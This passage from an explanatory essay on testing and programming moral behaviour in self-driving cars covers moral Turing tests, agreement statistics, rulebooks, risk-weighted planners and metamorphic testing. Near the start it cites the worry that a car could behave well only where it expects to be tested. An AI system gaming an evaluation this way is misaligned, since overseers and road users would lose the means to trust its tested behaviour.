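Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the whole approach because it is based on imitation. They argue that it leaves room for deception, poor reasoning and conduct that falls short of what the machine could do. A car could satisfy the judges by driving considerately only on the kinds of road where its makers expect a test. It could also satisfy them by matching a human driver who fails to check a blind spot, even though its own sensors cover every direction.

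Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would build a system that explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions, so that an inspector could check its reasoning and know in advance how it would behave. In the cyclist example, the inspector might find a rule about minimum passing distance and confirm that every overtaking plan has to satisfy it. This gives stronger assurance than any number of good drives, but a network trained on recordings may contain no such rule. Verification also shows only that the car follows its norms, so someone still has to judge whether the norms are good.

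Their criticism is strongest against a test given only once and in a known form. Testers can make deception harder by choosing scenes at random and monitoring the cars in service, and they can set the benchmark above ordinary human driving. Those changes would answer much of the complaint about imitation, but not the complaint that nobody can see why the car behaved as it did.

Others have defended the test. Haas treats it as a goal for designers in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*. Haas suggests using principles from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to study human moral thinking and then to build machines that pass. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). Diane Proudfoot replied that year, and Bohn answered her with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

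### What happened when people took the judges' seat

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed to be the first systematic trial. They asked 68 philosophy students to explain why ten actions were or weren't wrong. Some were serious, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best student answer for each action. GPT-4 answered the same questions once, with a limit on length.

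A sample of 286 American adults then compared the answers in pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Averaged over all the qualities, the typical participant preferred GPT-4's answer to the student's in only 1.4 more pairs out of ten than the reverse. Still, enough participants preferred GPT-4's answers for it to pass the comparative test.

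GPT-4 failed the original test. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Many said they recognised it by its word choice and length. GPT-4 therefore failed to imitate a human even though people preferred its answers, much as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, reported a similar preference among 230 people, who judged answers from the older GPT-3.5 models. Participants agreed more with the machine's moral judgements than with human ones, but less with any judgement they believed a machine had written. Studies that compare human and automated driving should therefore hide from participants which is which.

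Both experiments are out of date as evidence about language models, and neither is evidence about cars. The models explained judgements in writing, and most of the questions GPT-4 was asked had obvious answers. We can't learn anything about how a system would treat a cyclist on a road with a solid line from a few sentences on why armed robbery is wrong.

### What a 90 per cent score can hide

Testing conduct directly avoids that problem, but a high rate of agreement can still be misleading. Suppose a panel watches 1,000 encounters between a car and a pedestrian. The panel thinks the car should yield in 900 of them and go in the other 100, perhaps because the pedestrian is waving it on. A car that always yields would agree with the panel 90 per cent of the time without distinguishing between the two kinds of encounter.

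Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance here means that the car and the judges keep their overall rates of yielding but choose independently. The judges say "yield" 90 per cent of the time and the car yields every time, so p_e = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

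Researchers often use kappa to measure how well human raters agree. Aharoni and colleagues had two people sort participants' reasons for thinking that a computer had written an answer. Only one theme, rational versus emotional, reached moderate reliability, with a weighted kappa of 0.65, so they dropped the others from the analysis.

Now add a second car, which tries to tell the encounters apart and makes mistakes in both directions:

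| | Car that always yields | Car that tries to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Yields when judges want it to (of 900) | 900 | 850 |
| Goes when judges want it to (of 100) | 0 | 50 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

The second car has the higher kappa because it does respond to something in the scene. But it also drove on 50 times when the judges wanted it to yield, while the first car's only mistakes were waiting unnecessarily. If wrongly driving on is 20 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the first car's errors add up to 100 points and the second's to 1,050. Kappa measures whether a car discriminates between cases, and a car can do that fairly well and still be the more dangerous of the two. A tester should report both kinds of error separately. Someone must also make a moral judgement about how much worse one is than the other,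 because an agreement statistic can't determine that.

Like the plain agreement rate, kappa can hide errors that fall on one group, such as the cyclists in dark jackets. Suppose two cars each have 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with wheelchair users, and each car wrongly fails to yield 50 times. The first car's errors are spread evenly, so they affect two or three wheelchair users. The second car fails to yield to every wheelchair user and makes no other errors. Both cars agree with the judges 95 per cent of the time, and if the judges' verdicts were the same for both cars, their kappas are identical too, because the formula takes no account of who was crossing. Yet the second car would clearly breach the British draft principle on disproportionate risk.

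The obvious remedy is to require good agreement for each group separately, but this means deliberately testing the car with small groups. If a trial includes only ten wheelchair users and the car yields to all ten, its true failure rate with them could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 such encounters without a mistake. The number of groups also grows quickly if testers separately consider wheelchair users at night or in the rain.

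Equal treatment also does not always mean identical treatment. A car that starts moving eight seconds after any pedestrian steps into the road treats everyone alike in one sense, but it endangers anyone who needs twelve seconds to cross. The judges have to decide which similarities matter before a tester can check for self-consistency.

### Whose judgement?

All these calculations take the panel's verdict as correct. The majority of the public is an attractive panel because everyone uses the roads and has to live with the cars. But most people don't use a wheelchair, and a majority could be content with a car that rushes those who do. People's answers also vary with the wording of the question and sometimes from one week to the next.

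Experts know more than other people about stopping distances or about moral argument, but rarely about both. Traffic engineers can predict how many collisions a passing rule would cause, but they have no special authority on how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one. Ethicists have thought harder about such trade-offs, but those who read about driving reacted differently from those who watched it on video.

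People at risk know things that both groups may miss, such as how a close pass feels to a cyclist. They also have an interest in the answer, so cyclists might ask every car to wait indefinitely, and passengers might ask it to squeeze past. Their evidence about harm deserves a lot of weight, but letting either cyclists or passengers make the final decision would just shift the burden to the other.

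The law has the advantage that a legitimate authority made it and anyone can look it up. It is the natural source of minimum standards. But it settles few everyday trade-offs, and where it does, as with the solid line, reasonable people may want an exception.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think the search for the right moral judges starts from a mistake. On their account, a person asks a moral question about how to treat other people's interests, while a community asks a political question about its shared ends and how to achieve them. Whether someone late for a meeting should pay to override her car's safety features is a moral question, but whether the law should allow this is a political one. Choosing the values for software in every car on the road is also a political question.

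If Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues are right, a survey of individual moral opinions cannot set the standard, though it may inform the community's decision. Their approach fits the scale of the problem, because one setting in an ADS affects far more people than one driver's choice does. But it is weaker at protecting minorities. They judge political decisions by how well they promote the ends the community has chosen and ranked. A community that ranked punctual buses above access for disabled people could meet that criterion while leaving wheelchair users at the kerb, and explaining what was wrong with that would require a moral argument.

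### The same person as citizen and customer

Even a single person can give incompatible answers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) point out in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that manufacturers and regulators need to be consistent without causing public outrage or discouraging buyers, and that these aims can conflict.

Suppose a manufacturer programs its car to minimise deaths. The car will swerve into one passer-by to save several pedestrians, as many people would want. The same principle requires it to kill its own passenger to save several pedestrians, which may put off buyers. If the manufacturer always protects the passenger, its policy is consistent and it keeps its buyers, but the public may be outraged when the car runs over a crowd. The manufacturer could minimise deaths except when the victim would be the passenger, but this abandons the principle that justified hitting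 the passer-by.

Bonnefon and colleagues found signs of this conflict in six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23 per cent in another survey when it would save one.

People answered differently when asked what they would buy. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50. It was 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to reduce the total number of deaths. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that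 crash less often.

The survey respondents were paid 25 cents to consider hypothetical purchases, years before most of them could have ridden in a self-driving car. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car either, although the operator still has to attract them. The surveys also covered only crash dilemmas, but the same split between people's opinions and their choices could easily arise in ordinary driving. A person might tell a panel that cars should wait behind cyclists, then choose whichever taxi service gets her to work sooner. One manufacturer could match her choices as a customer and another her opinions as a citizen, and both could claim to agree with her judgement.

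### Combining lay and expert judgement

Bergmann and colleagues suggest a way for several kinds of judgement to correct one another. They put 189 people in a virtual-reality car heading towards obstacles in both lanes and gave them four seconds to choose a lane. Participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves, took the victims' ages into account, and would drive onto the pavement if this saved more lives. Most were recruited at a university and the average age was 24, so the sample did not represent the German public.

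The researchers want society to weigh these choices against social and legal norms and ethical theories, rather than treat them as instructions for a car. They propose using what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less defensible until the two fit. For example, the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinguishing victims by age conflicts with the participants' choices. Under this method, people would re-examine both, and may keep the ban if they can't defend their first reaction.

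Brophy's measures also mix sources, since he would compare systems' responses with diverse human judgements and have expert panels review those responses. But adding expert scores to public ones only produces an average, whereas participants using reflective equilibrium can reach an answer that none of them started with.

For example, suppose 70 per cent of a public panel want the car to cross the solid line and pass the cyclist. Cyclists reply that they would accept this only if the car leaves a two-metre gap, and a traffic engineer adds that the opposite lane must be visibly clear for the whole manoeuvre. The panel considers the rule with both conditions added, and 90 per cent now support it, including most of those who had wanted the car to wait. A tester could use the amended rule and record the objections of the remaining 10 per cent with it.

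The method doesn't specify who should take part or how long the discussion should last, and two panels could reach different stable answers. Bergmann and colleagues also expect people's intuitions to change as they get used to self-driving cars, so a manufacturer that built today's agreement into its software would have to be ready to revise the software.

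## How can a moral standard be written into driving software?

A panel may agree that a car can cross a solid line to pass a cyclist if it leaves enough room. Engineers then have to turn that agreement into something the car's software can calculate. Most of this work concerns the planner, the part of the ADS that chooses where the car goes next.

### How a planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner whose code anyone can inspect. It works in a repeating cycle:

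1. It generates many candidate trajectories, each of which is a path together with the car's speed along it. Behind the cyclist, some candidates stay in the lane and others cross the line at various points.
2. It predicts what everyone else will do. A neural network gives each road user a most likely path and a spread of possibilities around it, and the planner uses these to estimate the chance of a collision on each candidate.
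3. It sets aside candidates that fail basic requirements, provided that better ones remain, and gives each of the rest a cost.
4. It picks the candidate with the lowest cost, follows it for a single time step and starts again.

Engineers can make a moral choice at any point in this cycle. A planner that never generates a path across a solid line will wait behind every cyclist, however good its scoring is. Most proposals concern the scoring, though, and an early one shows what is hard about it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, suggested this cost for a trajectory X with possible outcomes x:

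f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here P is the probability of an outcome if the car takes that trajectory, and s is the outcome's severity. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically, and that the severities were the hardest morally because they put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

### The cyclist in numbers

Suppose a car is behind the cyclist on the road with the solid line, and its planner has two candidates. The table gives invented figures for each person's chance of serious injury, in units of one in a million. The oncoming driver is someone who might appear while the car is on the wrong side of the road.

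| | Waiting | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 0.5 |
| Car's occupant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Driver following behind | 1.5 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Total risk** | **3.5** | **2.8** |
| **Highest risk to one person** | **1.5** | **1.8** |

Given the same facts and correct arithmetic, a planner that minimises total risk overtakes, while one that protects the person most at risk waits. The second planner waits because overtaking would expose the oncoming driver to more danger than anyone faces if the car stays put.

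The choice of principle matters only when the oncoming driver's risk is between 1.5 and 2.5. Below that range both planners would overtake, and above it both would wait. Better sensors could therefore settle some of these cases without any moral argument, by showing that the true risk lies outside the range. But if a planner using the total-risk principle estimates the risk at 1.8 when it is really 2.6, it will overtake, whereas with an accurate estimate it would have waited.

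The table also leaves out the broken traffic rule, the passenger's delay and the cyclist's discomfort.

### Ranked rules

One way to include the traffic rule is to rank it against other rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse breach. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above 45 km/h by the greatest excess over the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because the scores are graded, a car that cannot avoid breaking a rule can still break it as little as possible.

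A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. In the cyclist example, suppose one rule measures total risk and another measures the time the car spends across the line. If the risk rule ranks higher, the car overtakes, because overtaking has a total risk of 2.8 compared with 3.5 for waiting, and the lower-ranked rule cannot change the result. The car waits if the line rule ranks higher.

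Engineers may also leave two rules unranked. If they did that here, neither manoeuvre would count as better, and the manufacturer could choose between them. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a regulator could fix the most important priorities and leave the details open. But a detail left open can be a moral question, as in the cyclist case. The ten British draft principles resemble a rulebook without any ranking.

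Censi and colleagues tested different rankings on the planner of a Renault Zoe. In one experiment, they made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when it was too late to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. They then ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those someone else had caused, regardless of severity. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming towards it on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

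Defining a single rule can involve a moral choice too. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores a car's failure to keep clear of other vehicles by its worst moment, but also offers a version that adds up every shortfall during the drive. The first version ranks a car that is often slightly too close above one that is much too close once, and the second may reverse that ranking.

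Strict ranking has an awkward consequence. If total risk ranks above the line, the car will cross the line to reduce the risk by 0.7 in a million, but also to reduce it by a thousandth of that. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold γ (gamma) below which violations don't count:

r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0}

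Here τ is the car's trajectory, r_τ is the range of violation scores that could result from it, and ρ is the method of reducing that range to one number. If the threshold for total risk is 4 in a million, both manoeuvres score zero for risk, so the rule about the line determines the choice and the car waits. If the threshold is 3 in a million, waiting scores 0.5 and overtaking still scores zero, so the car overtakes. The threshold makes the ranking more sensible, but someone has to choose its value.

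The choice of ρ matters just as much. The original rulebooks compared outcomes after they had happened, but a planner has to compare trajectories while other people's behaviour is still uncertain. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One might stumble into the road whatever the car does, and others might step out if the car slows, because they think it is giving way. The violation score for a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

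| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going in the centre of the lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, one metre out of the lane | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes the worst crash less severe, but it also makes a crash ten times as likely, so its average score is almost eight times that of keeping going. If the regulator accepts a collision chance of one in a thousand, the car can keep going. Under a stricter limit, it has to stop or leave its lane, depending on the threshold for lane keeping. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure of risk.

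A rulebook represents considerations such as safety and legality explicitly, and an inspector can trace a decision to the rule that settled it. This makes it closer to the verifiable system that Arnold and Scheutz wanted than to a set of memorised verdicts. But it contains only the order of the rules, not the reasons for that order, so a case like the ambulance behind the cyclist needs its own rule. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage for Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. NuTonomy's production code, for a limited area of operation, had about 15 rules.

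They argued that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers could set most of the other priorities. Some of the less critical rules, such as how much clearance to leave beyond a safe minimum, could come from data on local driving.

### Weighted risks

Many planners add up weighted penalties instead of ranking rules. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), this corresponds to a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. In a weighted sum, enough small gains can make up for a loss on something more important, which a strict ranking never permits. Chang and colleagues use weights to imitate a ranking by giving each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so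 breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. But this method counts only whether the car broke a rule, not how badly.

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses weights to distribute risk fairly. It defines each person's risk as the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H that the collision would do them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates harm from the change in velocity that a crash would cause. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

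Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 5, the cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. A second formula converts this change into the chance of serious injury:

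H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age and sex, as the German rules require.

The cost of a normal trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility, where mobility means making progress towards the destination. The risk part combines four principles:

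J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- **Bayes principle (J_B):** keep the average risk low. Counting all four people in the cyclist case, the average is 0.875 for waiting and 0.70 for overtaking.
- **Equality principle (J_E):** keep the differences between people's risks small. The average difference between any two of the four is 0.75 for waiting and 0.90 for overtaking.
- **Maximin principle (J_M):** keep the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is. This would probably favour waiting, because a head-on crash is worse than a bump from behind.
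- **Responsibility principle (J_R):** give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, though never ignore it entirely.

If only the Bayes and equality principles are used, with equal weights, the car overtakes, because overtaking scores 1.60 and waiting scores 1.625, and the lower score is preferred. The car would wait if equality counted just over a sixth more. Responsibility can also reverse the result. If the driver behind is tailgating and the planner therefore halves that driver's risk of 1.5, the total for waiting falls from 3.5 to 2.75, slightly below the 2.8 for overtaking.

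Equal weights are not fully neutral, because the maximin principle also requires a choice about how to scale harm, which affects the car's driving as much as choosing a weight does. The principle uses harm without multiplying it by probability, so a harm of 0.5 would far outweigh risks of a few millionths. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power γ, a different quantity from Wongpiromsarn's threshold. This power would have to be 20 to reduce 0.5 to about one millionth.

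The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It considers trajectories above this limit only if none fall within it, and then it chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and mobility. The researchers illustrate the limit with a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking would be too dangerous. In the numerical example, a limit of 1.6 in a million for any one person would have the same effect. A limit of zero would prevent any car from moving.

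Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios alongside a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. In the crashes that occurred in simulation, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

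In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. A manoeuvre it rates as safe may be dangerous for a driver who is unaware of the car in her blind spot. They built a planner that also estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. When the planner balanced the car's risk against other people's, the car's risk was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher than when the planner considered only the car, and the risk to each of the others was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. A purely altruistic setting did worse overall because it endangered the car without consistently protecting others much better. The percentages may not apply to real traffic, because the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by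 hand and these drivers did not react to the car.

These planners represent some moral reasons directly, since danger to a cyclist enters the calculation as danger to a cyclist, but they leave out others. Geisslinger and colleagues' cost function has no separate term for obeying the law. It also counts only harm from collisions, so it would leave out the danger that delay poses to a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car. The only uncertainty their planner covers is about where other people will go, so if the cameras miss a cyclist altogether, it assigns her zero risk. Engineers would have to allow for road users the car might have missed, for example by treating a blind bend as if a car could come round it.

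### The ADC model as a score

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, people assess three things when making moral judgements, two of which are total risk and legality. Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed building all three into cars instead of relying on a single moral theory. He argued that human moral judgement is both flexible and stable because of how people combine the three, and that AI had not yet achieved both.

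A car has no intentions to assess in the ordinary sense. Cecchini and Dubljević, in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, therefore translate the three components into driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, and suggest different ethical settings for each. In its simplest form, the resulting score for a manoeuvre would be

S = w_A·A + w_D·D + w_C·C

Suppose each component runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Waiting and overtaking show equally good driving style, so A makes no difference. D is 1 for waiting and 0 for crossing the line. For C, an engineer might set the worst case at a total risk of 10 in a million, which gives 0.65 for waiting and 0.72 for overtaking. The car then overtakes only if consequences have more than 14 times the weight of rules. If the engineer had set the worst case at 4 in a million, the gap between the two values of C would be 0.175 instead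 of 0.07, and consequences would need only about six times the weight of rules. So a public vote on the weights would settle little if an engineer then chose the scale.

The experiments on the model don't supply the weights either, since the effect of rule-keeping on the ethicists' ratings changed direction between text and video. A planner would also have to estimate risk to fill in C, and any perception error would carry over into the score.

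Whether such a car has moral reasons in its software depends on how engineers use the model, which includes three kinds of consideration that people care about. Cecchini and colleagues think this division makes judgement easier to model computationally. But if engineers choose the weights only to predict people's ratings, the score is a compact way of reproducing their verdicts. A plain weighted sum also leaves out interactions, such as a siren making the painted line matter less, unless engineers add terms for them.

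### Learning from people

Engineers can train a network on examples instead of writing down rules or weights. In imitation learning, they show the network recordings of human driving and adjust it until its planned paths are as close as possible to the paths people took. A common measure of closeness is the average squared distance between the two paths over many moments.

Scoring a path by its average squared distance from the paths people drove can favour a dangerous choice when drivers disagree. Suppose that half of the recorded drivers stayed directly behind a cyclist and the other half moved three metres to one side to pass. The path with the smallest average squared distance lies one and a half metres to that side, where nobody drove and where the car might clip the cyclist. A network can avoid this by proposing several distinct paths with a probability for each. Someone then has to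 decide whether the car should take the most common path, which would make the majority's habits its moral standard.

A network can also learn from ratings. People watch two manoeuvres and say which is better, and the software looks for scores that predict their answers. A standard formula for the share of people who prefer overtaking is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the score for overtaking minus the score for waiting. If 70 per cent of people prefer overtaking, d is 0.85, and if they are evenly split, it is zero. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from how people drive to a cost function that would explain it. Censi and colleagues mention it as a way to learn individual rules.

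Training a network on recorded driving or people's ratings rewards it for matching their habits or verdicts, whether or not it learns the reasons behind them. The people who choose the drivers and raters determine how much weight each consideration gets, often without seeing those weights. When the car's perception is poor or the scene is unlike any in the recordings, the network still produces a path, and there may be no sign that this path is less reliable than any other.

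Engineers can limit the damage by combining learning with explicit rules. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks can compare candidate paths from either a program or a trained network, so a network could generate paths past the cyclist and a rulebook could rule out those that come too close. In Censi and colleagues' design, the rules learned from local drivers rank below the safety rules, so even deliberately corrupted data could not override the safety rules. The cyclist's protection still depends on how good the top-ranked rules are.

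### Asking the public for weights

Whichever formula engineers use, someone has to choose its numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues left their weights open because they thought all road users should agree on them, though they also considered letting countries or individual users choose. A personal setting would be unfair to the cyclist, who would bear part of the risk but have no say in the passenger's choice.

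Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, began by asking people what should go into the formula. They find the ADC model too coarse to specify which features a car should consider, and prefer a longer weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ w_i · u_i(A_i(x))

Each A_i is an attribute of the situation x, such as physical harm or legality. The function u_i measures how good or bad a given amount of that attribute is, and w_i is its weight. The researchers drew up 11 attributes, largely from medical ethics, and gave 100 people a set of traffic scenarios on paper, some critical, with a high probability of harm, and others ordinary. Participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5 and explained their answers. They could also add attributes, and they added two, environmental harm and energy efficiency.

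The relevance of four attributes differed significantly between critical and ordinary scenarios: physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the car's action, and the cost of damage to the car. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may need to change with the level of danger. That seems reasonable, but a planner would need a boundary between critical and ordinary situations, and a small change in estimated risk near that boundary could make the car drive quite differently. The participants were also all under 35 and recruited on a campus. In the full scheme, a public body such as a legislature would appoint people to represent society, and their judgements would keep updating the formula.

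Ratings of relevance should not be used directly as weights in the formula. Suppose people rate physical harm 5 and legality 4, and an engineer uses those figures as weights, with both attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. Crossing the line would then count as much as an 80 per cent chance of serious injury, a comparison the raters never made, and the car would wait behind the cyclist in almost any circumstances.

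It is better to ask people to choose between manoeuvres and work out the weights from their choices. Suppose 70 per cent of a panel prefer overtaking when it lowers total risk by 0.7 in a million, and 40 per cent prefer it when it lowers the risk by only 0.3 in a million. Let a be the weight of each one-in-a-million unit of risk and b the weight of crossing the line. The formula for preferences gives 0.7a − b = 0.85 in the first scene and 0.3a − b = −0.41 in the second, so a is about 3.1 and b about 1.3. Crossing the line therefore counts for as much as 0.43 units of risk, and the panel would be evenly divided if overtaking lowered the risk by that amount.

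Regulators can debate that definite figure, but using it means assuming that the panel shares one set of weights. If drivers would cross the line for a gain of 0.1 and non-drivers only for a gain of 2, a single figure in between may suit neither group. Wongpiromsarn cites research on preferences between driving trajectories that found people disagree about the best way to drive. Few people have a feeling for risks of one in a million, so the panel's answers might also depend heavily on how the researchers presented the risks.

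### What commercial cars do

The companies now running self-driving cars have made little public about how they make these choices. The paper on nuTonomy's rulebooks is unusually open, but it dates from 2019. Censi and colleagues also warned that their examples were simplified and did not necessarily represent the company's current or future products.

Most of the other evidence is video of the cars on the road. Chang and colleagues describe two examples. In one, a scooter rider falls out of a bicycle lane in front of a Waymo car, which swerves into the next lane and almost into oncoming traffic. They interpret this as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping. In the other, a self-driving Tesla enters the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

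The interpretation of the Waymo video convincingly describes what the car did. The Tesla's behaviour is harder to interpret, because a large puddle can hide a pothole or make a car skid, and the software may have treated it as an obstacle. Neither video shows whether the manoeuvre came from a ranking, a set of weights or a pattern learned from human drivers. Each also shows only one occasion, so a Tesla that crosses the line for a puddle might still wait behind a cyclist.

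## How can ethical driving be tested in simulation?

A video of real traffic shows what a car did once, but in a simulator, testers can send the same software past the same cyclist thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, without endangering anyone. They still have to decide whether the car behaved well each time. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for the rule that determines whether a test passes or fails.

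Many test oracles simply check whether the car hit anything, ran a red light or reached its destination. The simulator can also record that the car spent 40 seconds behind a cyclist, but people disagree about whether that is too long, and no panel could judge every scene that a simulator can generate. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for an agreed answer, and what a test measures depends on which substitute it uses.

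### Changing one feature of a scene

Metamorphic testing compares a program's results on related inputs, so testers don't need to know the right answer. For example, they may not know the shortest route across a large city, but if a route planner's shortest route gets longer when a new road opens, the planner has a fault.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied this idea to unavoidable crashes. They took four principles from sources that included the Moral Machine survey and the German Ethics Commission's rules, and turned each into a relation that software can check:

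- **Equal treatment:** if two scenes differ only in a protected characteristic, such as someone's age, sex or skin tone, the car drives identically in both.
- **People before animals:** the car is less likely to hit a person than an animal.
- **Fewer casualties:** if one lane contains fewer people than the other, the car causes no more casualties than that smaller number.
- **Traffic rules:** if the people in one lane are crossing illegally and those in the other are not, the car is more likely to hit the people crossing illegally.

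In symbols, the equal-treatment relation is

r(s₁) = r(s₂) and p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂) → π(s₁) = π(s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are two scenes, r is their ordinary features, such as speeds and positions, p is the protected characteristics of the people in them, and π is how the car drives.

The same check works for details that aren't protected characteristics. Suppose a simulated car leaves 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist in a bright jacket. The tester changes the jacket to a dark one, keeps everything else the same, and runs the scene again. If the car now leaves 0.9 metres, it has failed, and the tester can tell this without knowing how much room a cyclist ought to get. The tester would run each scene several times and allow a small tolerance, because simulated sensor noise can shift the car's path by a few centimetres.

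Now suppose the car leaves half a metre in both scenes. It passes the test despite driving dangerously close to both cyclists, because the equal-treatment relation measures only whether the car's behaviour is consistent.

Each of the other three relations instead judges the car by a moral rule that the researchers chose, so it measures agreement with that rule and is only as good as the rule. The relation about traffic rules has the weakest support. Tang and colleagues base it on a survey in which 86 per cent of respondents would have the car hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. As written, the relation also ignores how many people are at risk, so a car would have to be more likely to hit three people crossing on red than one person crossing on green.

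Even equal treatment is a doubtful requirement outside a crash. A car that leaves more room for children than for adults would fail the equal-treatment relation, because age is a protected characteristic. Yet under the British draft principles, cars should be considerate around children, and most parents would want the extra room. The German ban on distinguishing people by age concerns unavoidable accidents, so testers can't simply extend it to ordinary driving.

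Tang and colleagues' program alters existing scenes, runs the original and altered versions, and saves the cases in which a relation fails. They tested it on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator, and started the car at speeds such as 100 km/h so that it couldn't stop in time. When a woman was on the crossing ahead and a girl was in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. When a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

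These examples are illustrations and don't include failure rates. The case of the girl may also have nothing to do with age, since a car that always swerves left in an emergency would hit whoever was standing there. Testers could check for this by swapping the woman and the girl. If the car still hit the girl, they would have to find out why. The fault could lie in perception rather than planning, as Tang and colleagues cite a finding that perception models miss children more often than they miss adults.

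### Changing the reasons

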